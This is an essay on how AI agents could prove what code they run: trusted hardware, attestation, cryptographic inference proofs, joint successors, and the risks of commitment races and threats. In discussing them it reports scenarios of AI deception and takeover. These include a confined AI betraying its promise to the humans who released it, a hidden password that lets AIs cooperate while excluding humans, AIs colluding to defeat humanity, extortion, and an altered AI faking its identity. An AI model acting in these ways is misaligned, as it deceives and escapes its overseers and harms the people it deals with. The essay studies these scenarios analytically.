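Suppose Alice's AI watches Bob's AI install FairBot an hour before the game starts. Bob's AI could replace FairBot during that hour, or leave it running and send its move from a second machine. An altered AI could also keep a copy of its original self in a sealed-off part of its system and have that copy answer any questions meant to establish its identity.

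It is harder to show that no other program is running than to show that one is, because an observer who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the challenges of checking agreements about AI and calls it an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims.

### Devices that both sides can trust

In an older LessWrong discussion, a participant asked Dai how one agent could prove its source code to another, and described the one method he could imagine:

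1. Both AIs watch the construction of a secure recording device. Alice's AI can see that the device is secure, and Bob's AI can see that it only records and isn't, for example, a bomb.
2. Alice's AI hands the device to Bob's AI.
3. Bob's AI rewrites itself to run the agreed code while the device records.
4. Bob's AI returns the device, and Alice's AI reads the recording.

This shows what Bob's AI installed during the third step, but Bob's AI may have rewritten itself again since then, and the device recorded only the hardware it had access to. The method also gives Alice's AI advance notice of the proof. The participant pointed out that this notice weakens Dai's extortion example, because a causal agent could rewrite itself before handing over the device that the extortionist needs.

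*Building trusted third parties* proposes a way to make such devices when one side has to supply the design. Alice provides a machine that builds copies of itself. In each generation, Bob picks one copy to take apart and another to continue the process. Alice can get away with planting a flaw only if Bob takes apart a clean copy and keeps a flawed one each time. Her chance of success halves with each generation and is about one in a thousand after ten.

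The essay assumes that successful cheating is worth 5 to Alice and an honest deal is worth 1. After three generations, cheating is worth 5/8 on average, so Alice does better with an honest deal. Each finished machine must be able to detect tampering, hold the secret keys that protect its messages, and destroy those keys if anyone opens the machine.

The main danger is a flaw that passes from one generation to the next but erases itself when an inspection begins. To prevent this, the essay proposes separating each machine's computer, which has read-only programs, from the part that does the assembly. Bob would cut the power and pull the two apart before inspecting them. The protocol could still fail if one side has far better technology, or knows physics that lets it scan or alter matter from a distance. Two AIs from different planets would find it hard to rule this out.

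Another forum proposal uses timing and needs no new hardware. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Bob's processor works. She writes a program that takes 10 seconds to unpack itself on that processor but would take 20 seconds on the fastest machine that could simulate the processor. Once unpacked, the program creates a secret and uses it to set up an encrypted connection with her. If she hears back after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran directly on the real processor, unless Bob has a faster chip that Alice doesn't know about.

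### A joint successor

Two agents could also avoid proving anything about themselves by building a new agent, a joint successor, to act for both. They would build it on neutral ground, where both can watch closely, and give it goals that combine theirs in agreed proportions. LessWrong participants attribute this idea to Yudkowsky.

One defender of the idea argued that this is much easier than mutual inspection, because an agent under inspection controls its own surroundings and has a reason to deceive the inspector. On neutral ground, both agents have equal control, and neither has to expose its own workings.

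If the successor controls everything at stake, the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears because only one agent is choosing. But the original agents must first give up control. A critic said this brings back the original problem, since one agent could secretly build another successor that serves only that agent, or attack while the other puts its resources into the joint project. The defender thought the joint successor would outcompete the original agents even if they stayed active, and compared the joint successor to the United Nations. The critic answered that the United Nations can't enforce its decisions.

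The defender suggested including in the payoffs a chance that each agent detects a betrayal before it happens. If both agents get 0 after a detected betrayal, honesty is better when this chance is above one third, as with decisions that leak. Building the successor on neutral ground makes its flaws easier to detect, but doesn't make it easier to detect what an agent is building at home.

Agents that control distant regions would also need a copy of the successor in each region and some way to stop the copies from diverging.

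### Audits and spare computing power

Another proposal is for each agent to keep detailed logs that the other can check at any time. The logs would have to match both the agreed code and everything the agent has visibly done.

To save work, Alice's AI could re-run a random sample of the logged steps. If a fraction *f* of the steps are false, the chance that a sample of *k* steps includes at least one false step is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. When 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 300 includes a false one about 95% of the time. But a betrayal may need only one false step, and if the log has a million steps, a sample of 300 will miss it 99.97% of the time. Alice's AI could always check the step that produces the move, but Bob's AI logs that step only when it makes the move, which is too late in a one-shot game.

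Re-running a step is also informative only if the same input always gives the same output. Ordinary AI systems don't guarantee this, because rounding can vary slightly with how the computer groups its work. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that removing this variation lowers performance by about 5%.

Each side may also distrust the other's recording equipment. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a workaround by Cankaya that uses optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics. Each side can then use its own computers to record the same data entering and leaving a building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a monitoring system for existing AI hardware that keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility. Critics point out that such schemes cover only enrolled computers. If monitoring slows those computers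 down, their owners have a reason to do important work on other computers.

The participant who proposed open logs recognised that an agent could use them to show that it is running the agreed code, but not that it is running nothing else. He suggested filling the other agent's spare computing power with work that is hard to do but easy to check, such as finding an input that produces a given output from a hash function. Hash functions scramble data and are very hard to reverse.

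Suppose Bob's AI has 100 units of computing power and the agreed program needs 60. Alice's AI demands enough solved puzzles to use up the other 40. If Bob's AI has secretly learned to solve the puzzles twice as fast, it has 20 units left for other programs. If it has another 50 units in a hidden building, it can use all of those too. Alice's AI therefore has to know how much computing power Bob's AI has in total, which again requires showing that something does not exist.

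The two agents could use standard hardware to make such tricks harder. But an agent that uses all its spare power on puzzles has none left to defend itself, so the proposer thought the method would suit very short negotiations or unequal parties. He compared it to a feudal lord who keeps his vassals too busy to plot and protects them in return.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some computers can already provide evidence of what they are running, a process called attestation. When software starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the code it expects.

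Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a system that combines Intel processors with Nvidia's B200 chips. The hardware encrypts data in memory and on the connections between chips so that the machine's operator can't read or change it. On a well-configured system, this protection slowed language models by about 1–3% and training on eight chips by 10–13%. Poor configurations caused slowdowns of 30–40%. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that the slowdown on Nvidia's older H100 chips was 4–8% and shrank as the workload grew.

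Attestation therefore takes little effort, but it proves only what software the machine loaded at launch. If that software can later load new instructions, the fingerprint does not cover them. Attestation also does not show what other machines are doing. If Bob's AI proves that it loaded FairBot on one computer, Alice's AI still has to know that Bob's AI will make its move from that computer.

Anyone who relies on attestation must also trust the chip manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this includes trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Asad and Grunseid measured only the protection's overhead and did not test whether it works. A superintelligence that physically possessed the chip would put the protection to a very demanding test. Two AIs from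 different planets would have no manufacturer that both trust.

The other agent must also be able to connect the fingerprint to code it understands. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran in a protected environment for AVERI, an outside evaluator. The system would start only after both sides approved the code, but some of the code was proprietary, and AVERI had to accept that it couldn't inspect that part. External reviewers had validated how Google builds the operating system, but an outsider couldn't reproduce a build exactly without the private signing keys used to make it.

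Attestation could also allow a limited kind of joint successor. Schneier (2025), in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, discusses a proposal to use AI models as go-betweens for problems that existing cryptography can't handle. Two agents could inspect such a model, load it onto attested hardware, give it their private information and receive only its decision. Both would have to trust the model as well as the hardware.

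### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a response, without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). The owner then attaches to each response a proof that the model with those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

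To produce such a proof, the owner's computer turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate results. Random challenges then combine the equations into a few that a verifier can check quickly. If any part of the calculation is false, the combined equations almost certainly fail. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the chance that a false claim survives a round of checking is about 2^−103, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

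In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a system for proving responses from very large models. The table compares it with Solberg's Sable and the earlier zkLLM. The figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

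| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 s for one inference | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

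According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), another system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model that FlashProve uses. Progress has been fast, though the systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

Proving a response still takes much more computing time than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary use of its model.

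These proofs establish that a particular model gives a particular output for a particular input. Song notes that such a proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the calculation, not which machine performed it. Bob's AI could therefore prove that FairBot outputs "cooperate" and then defect. Omega could prevent this by accepting only moves that come with a valid proof that the committed program outputs them. It would then not matter what else Bob's AI was running, because no other program could produce an acceptable move. But two agents without an Omega would need some other way to enforce this rule.

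The verifier has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, according to Help Net Security. Still, two AIs from different planets could each study the mathematics and write their own checking software, whereas neither could make the other's chip manufacturer trustworthy.

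The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which doesn't always behave like the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original about the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. An agent could avoid the mismatch by running the whole-number version itself, if it could accept some loss of accuracy. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is very little for an agent that has to read its opponent's code and reason about it.

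Song's FlashProve-Next works with ordinary models by checking random samples of their calculations. With the default settings, it can accept a response even if almost half the calculation or almost half the tokens break the rules. The checks are still enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model for the whole response. But a single token may separate "cooperate" from "defect," and Song says the system is not guaranteed to catch such small changes.

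### When the code is a neural network

As Marcellino warned, knowing an agent's code may not be enough if the agent is a neural network. A network's weights come from training and aren't instructions a programmer wrote. With ordinary software, people can read the source code and check that the running program matches it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that large language models break this link between source code and running program. To reconstruct such a model, one would need its training data, settings, software tools and hardware configuration as well as its code and weights.

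Testing can't show that the network never defects, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of just 100 tokens, and the network might defect on only a few of them. Alice's AI would need a proof that covers every prompt, which may be too hard to find. It could instead run the network on the exact input the network will receive in the game, but if the network responds by simulating Alice's AI, this leads back to the regress.

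One forum participant thought that whatever makes it hard for people to tell whether an AI is deceiving them would also make it hard for AIs to trust each other. If so, it is hard to claim both that superintelligences will be inscrutable to humans and that they will understand one another, unless they are much better than people at analysing neural networks or are built differently.

### Simpler delegates

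An agent too complicated to understand could let a simple program act for it. In a forum exchange about cooperation between superintelligences, one participant proposed that each submit a delegate to a closed arena. The delegates would read each other's code and negotiate, and only the result would leave the arena. The superintelligences could keep their own code secret.

Each superintelligence would have a reason to make its delegate easy to predict, just as the designer of a conditional cooperator does. FairBot, for example, is short enough for people to understand, and proving a short program's output should take far less computation than proving the output of a network with billions of weights.

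A critic replied that each superintelligence would send a delegate that knew nothing of its real plans, use it to win as many concessions as possible, and then break the agreement. He imagined ten AIs agreeing to defeat humanity and share what they take. Nine of them would then turn on the tenth, and the betrayals would continue.

The participant who proposed delegates agreed that the main difficulty is making it common knowledge that everyone will respect the result. He assumed this without claiming to have shown it. But he argued that fighting over whether to respect an agreement is itself wasteful, so the superintelligences would have a reason to coordinate on that too, though they would still need a way to do it.

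Delegates work in Dai's game if Omega treats a delegate's output as the player's move. Without Omega, a delegate needs control over what its owner has promised. *building trusted third parties* suggests a contract under which Bob keeps his assets until Alice hands over hers. Two superintelligences could also transfer their assets to the delegates before negotiating. Each would then have to verify who controls the assets, which may be easier than verifying how a neural network will decide.

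## What changes when cooperation depends on proof

Every way of proving what code an agent runs requires some contact between the agents, since even a cryptographic proof has to reach the agent that checks it. Agents that can never exchange anything can only infer each other's decision procedures.

### Agents that never meet

Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that such agents could still cooperate. The universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations that humans will never reach, and some of their members may reason about decisions much as humans do. As with twins, if humans take those agents' values into account, those agents are more likely to take human values into account too.

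None of the agents can check what the others did, but Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft* explains that they only need to know, before deciding, that the others reason similarly. The agents that receive help don't have to be the ones that return it. One civilisation might help another that can do nothing for it, because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the first.

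A requirement of proof would end this kind of cooperation, because no agent could show a distant one which program it was running.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, worked out when such a compromise benefits an agent. Under the payoffs used here, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 3. Suppose the universe contains many agents that reason alike, each with one of two sets of values. If a fraction *p* of them hold the other values, an agent gains 3*p* on average when they compromise. But it also loses 1 − *p*, because the agents that share its values compromise too. It therefore gains overall only if *p* is above one quarter.

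In a more detailed version, each agent divides its resources between the two sets of values, with diminishing returns. The table shows the results if value grows with the square root of the resources spent and both sides are equally unsure about each other.

| Chance that a distant agent holds the other values | Share of resources each agent gives to the other values | Gain over not cooperating |
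|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gains shrink quickly because agents that expect less help also give less. They shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

Distant agents must also settle on the same compromise without negotiating. Treutlein showed that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, because otherwise another arrangement would be better for someone and worse for nobody. He suggested the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains, as a natural choice. But some agents can occasionally do better by leaving the general compromise and making a smaller one among themselves.

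In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that evidential cooperation should influence what humans or early AIs do, and probably doubts it for superintelligences too. One reason is that an agent's decisions may correlate much more with those of agents that share its values than with those of other agents. In the two-group example with equal numbers, suppose an agent's compromising makes those who share its values 90% more likely to compromise. The agent then loses unless those with the other values also become at least 30% more likely to compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Overview* of this work that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

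### Threats that an agent can prove

For agents that do meet, proof makes both threats and promises more credible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the inability to make credible threats or promises as an important cause of failed cooperation. A player can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by committing to cooperate only if the other player does, but the same ability lets a player commit to punishing anyone who refuses a demand.

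Dai's example of the alien AI that demands 99% of another AI's resources shows the danger. Suppose each AI has 100 units and a war would destroy everything.

| What happens | Target ends with | Alien ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The alien makes no threat | 100 | 100 |
| The target gives in | 1 | 199 |
| The target refuses and they fight | 0 | 0 |

If the alien has proved that it will fight, a target that treats this as settled gives in and keeps 1. If the alien only says it will fight, it may be bluffing, and refusing is worth 100 times the chance of a bluff. The target should then give in only if it is more than 99% sure that the threat is real. Extreme demands therefore need something close to proof, while for a demand of half its resources the target would have to be only more than 50% sure.

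*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports the even stronger result that slight errors in observing the first player's move remove the advantage of moving first. If the second player is already certain what the first will do, she attributes any contrary evidence to error. Her response then doesn't depend on what the first player actually does, so the first player gains nothing by committing. This reasoning doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomise.

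Whether a provable threat benefits the agent making it also depends on how the target makes decisions. The alien risks 100 to win another 99, so it expects to gain only if the target is more than about 50% likely to give in. Dai's causal agent would give in, but an updateless agent might refuse all such demands. If the alien can predict that refusal, it has no reason to make the threat.

Some aliens might make the threat regardless of the target's policy. If a fraction *s* of them do, a policy of refusing is worth 100(1 − *s*) on average. A policy of giving in is worth 1 if every alien threatens targets that give in, so refusing is better unless *s* is above 99%. But Dai said only that an updateless agent *might* deter the alien, because nobody had fully specified the theory.

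Refusing threats can still end badly. In 1984, Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom forces the other to work by threatening to blow up the island. The victim makes himself always ignore threats, and since both can see each other's dispositions, this frees him. Then his former master forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. A logical decision theorist could answer that the victim can benefit from the disposition only if he really would refuse.

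A target can sometimes give in without making threats profitable. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a policy from Yudkowsky's fiction for dividing a sum of money. Suppose two players are dividing 12 coins, and the first offers the second 5 and keeps 7. The second thinks 6 each would be fair, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The first player then expects slightly less than 6, so he can't gain from an unfair offer. If he made the offer because he honestly disagreed about what was fair, they still usually reach a deal. In Dai's example, a target that gives in half the time leaves the alien with 99.5 on average, slightly less than if the alien had made no threat.

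This works less well if the first player can make another offer. With 10 coins, he could begin by offering 1, which the second player accepts slightly more than half the time, and offer 5 if she refuses. He would keep about 7 coins on average. The second player can prevent this by always rejecting first offers, or by refusing to consider a second one, but she may then miss a better offer that he had a legitimate reason to make.

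Dai raised a more basic difficulty. You swerve when a boulder rolls towards your car because the boulder won't respond to your policy, so other agents have a reason to appear equally unresponsive. A defender of the policy answered that drivers should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders made to influence them. This requires telling the two apart. Another participant pointed out that the threatener and the target face much the same problem, because each gains if it ignores the other's policy while the other responds to its policy.

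### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, so each wants to commit before the other does. In Chicken, this can lead each driver to throw out the steering wheel before seeing the other do so, and they crash.

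An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning, through simulation or otherwise, what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. Agents would collectively do better to learn more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

Even a commitment to resist bullying can cause a war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs modify themselves to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand, but they define fairness differently. In the earlier choice among three deals, an AI that wants to save lives might insist on the deal with the largest product of gains, while an AI that wants paperclips might insist on the one with the most equal proportional gains. Each would see the other as a bully, and if their commitments were binding, reading each other's code would only confirm that they were going to fight.

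In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, one participant objected that a commitment is useless unless the other agent learns of it. If a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, her opponent gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is also a kind of commitment, and two blindfolded drivers can still crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued that an AI could resist this pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days and now thinks the approach might only keep small conflicts between commitments from becoming disasters.

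Agents could also agree in advance to make conflict less harmful. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions safe Pareto improvements, which restrict the commitments agents can make in ways guaranteed to leave no one worse off. For example, two AIs might agree to simulate any war between them and accept the simulated result. But each would need good reason to believe the other would accept defeat.

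Commitment races matter less for civilisations that never meet and don't model each other in detail. One participant in the discussion of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* thought that commitment races made little sense in that setting. Such civilisations are less able to benefit from cooperation but also harder to threaten.

### Revealing code without revealing everything

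An agent that shows its code may also reveal secrets that others can use against it. If Alice's AI can see the lowest offer that Bob's AI would accept, it has no reason to offer more. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make both their actions and what they reveal depend on each other's programs.

Their main example is a dispute over territory, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob rule two countries, the territory is worth 1, and a war would reduce each ruler's payoff by 0.1. Bob would win 80% of the time if his army is strong and 40% if it is weak, and Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that it is strong. Bob's expected payoff from war is therefore 0.7 if his army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak.

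If Alice offers Bob 0.7 of the territory, he always accepts and she keeps 0.3. If she offers 0.3, a weak Bob accepts and a strong Bob fights, so she averages 0.58. She therefore makes the lower offer. If Bob is strong, they fight, and she gets 0.1 and he gets 0.7. Both would have preferred a peaceful split of 0.2 for Alice and 0.8 for Bob.

Bob could let Alice's inspectors see his army, but they would also discover where his defences are weakest. If a surprise attack there would cost him 0.3, he could end up with only 0.4, so he keeps them out. In simpler cases, the ability to reveal information is enough to prevent war, because strong rulers reveal their strength and everyone infers that those who hide it are weak. Alice can infer less from Bob's refusal, because even a strong ruler has weak points to hide.

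Conditional disclosure solves this, because Bob's program lets the inspectors in only if Alice's program will then offer him 0.8 and not attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that programs like these can support any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as they could get if the others punished them while keeping their own secrets. These include every outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another.

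They also designed a program that doesn't require its opponents to run identical code. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability *ε*, it reveals its information unconditionally. Otherwise, it usually reveals the information only to programs that would also reveal theirs and keep to the agreement. The programs share random numbers so that their simulations end. When *ε* is 1%, a player who submits a different program can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

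But sharing a program may reveal the secrets stored in it before the program has decided whether to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for decisions separate from private information. Alternatively, the AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to reveal anything else. Current AI systems can't do this, and AIs from developers who never coordinated may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

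An agent that can infer another's secrets doesn't need the other agent to disclose them. Conditional disclosure therefore protects a weak point only from opponents that couldn't have found it by simulation or reasoning.

### Humans and other weaker agents

Some agents may be able to read or simulate others that can't read or simulate them. Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that logical decision theory gives a superintelligence no reason to be kind to humans who can't read or simulate it. As under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent that follows the theory normally defects against anything that would cooperate whatever the agent did, such as a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

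Soares imagined people who have confined an AI that wants paperclips and are deciding whether to release it in exchange for half the universe. They don't fully understand its code, but they guess there is a 50% chance it would keep its promise. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than what the next AI might offer, so they release it. An AI that planned to betray them would have looked the same to them, and they would have released it too. The AI is therefore a hidden defector, and by breaking its promise it gets the whole universe instead of half.

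The AI has a reason to keep its promise only if people are less than half as likely to release an AI that would break the promise as one that would keep it. If they would release an honest AI 90% of the time, they must release a treacherous one less than 45% of the time. Soares thought people could meet this condition only if they understood the AI's mind in depth. He argued that with that understanding, they could probably build an AI that benefited them without any bargain.

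The AI could also make itself understandable and trustworthy to other superintelligences while excluding humans. Soares suggested that it might hide a password in a part of its code that humans don't understand, cooperate with agents that could read it, and betray those that couldn't.

Requiring proof could in principle help humans, because checking a proof can be much easier than predicting a superintelligence. People might be able to verify a simple delegate that controls what the AI has promised. They would still have to state precisely what they wanted, which Soares considered a hard problem. He also expected a real superintelligence to manipulate people or break out instead of bargaining with them.

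Dai agreed that humans can't currently make such predictions, but argued that Yudkowsky's older view implied they could. In 2009, Dai and Yudkowsky discussed a game in which only smart players could work out which rounds others would observe. Yudkowsky argued that smart players should cooperate even in the unobserved rounds, because less intelligent players would predict their general policy and respond to it. Dai took this to mean that humans could cooperate with a superintelligence by building it, and that it would cooperate by treating them well. Dai therefore thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that Soares was criticising.

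Yudkowsky replied that by "dumb" players he had meant players who couldn't compute the pseudorandom numbers that determined which rounds were observed. They could otherwise simulate the other players accurately. He said he hadn't realised that they were talking about humans. Dai pointed to an old comment in which Yudkowsky had discussed how Dai, a human, was simulating a smart player. That comment gives Dai's reading some support, but Yudkowsky's clarified argument applies only to agents that can simulate each other well.

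Another participant said that building a superintelligence isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because humans can't make their choice depend on the AI's. Dai objected that the Prisoner's Dilemma was designed to rule out such dependence, and that Yudkowsky's innovation was to suggest that simulation or inference could create it anyway.

### Would AIs coordinate well with each other?

In 2019, Dai also suggested that AIs could coordinate much more easily than people, for example by merging into a single agent whose values combine theirs, as with a joint successor. Yudkowsky is more confident, and expects sufficiently intelligent agents to bargain in ways that give none of them a reason to try to outwit the others or commit before them.

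One critic asked why superintelligences would all adopt such a policy. A young superintelligence that believed most others were simulating it and adjusting to its behaviour would have reason to be stubborn. If it met another that had reached the same conclusion, both might lose. The critic thought their early beliefs could keep them from ever converging on one idea of fairness.

Dai was also less sure than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He said that everyone who had worked on the problem seemed to have got stuck at about the same place. Humans often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might do the same. Dai thought an elite of superintelligences might cooperate and exploit the rest. This could be much worse than exploitation among humans, since an AI could use threats to make its victims build a new AI that served it and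 hand over control.

Kokotajlo considers commitment races one of the most important problems to work on, but he is more optimistic about the outcome. He compared these races to kidnapping. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to be better than humans at creating such institutions, and thinks they could postpone dangerous commitments until they understand bargaining better. DiGiovanni and other researchers who worry about commitment races answer that an AI may fear losing bargaining power if it waits.

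Merging doesn't remove this problem, because the AIs must first agree on how much weight the new agent will give each one's values. If two AIs have each made a binding commitment to insist on at least 60% of the weight, they can't merge, even if each can prove exactly what code it is running.
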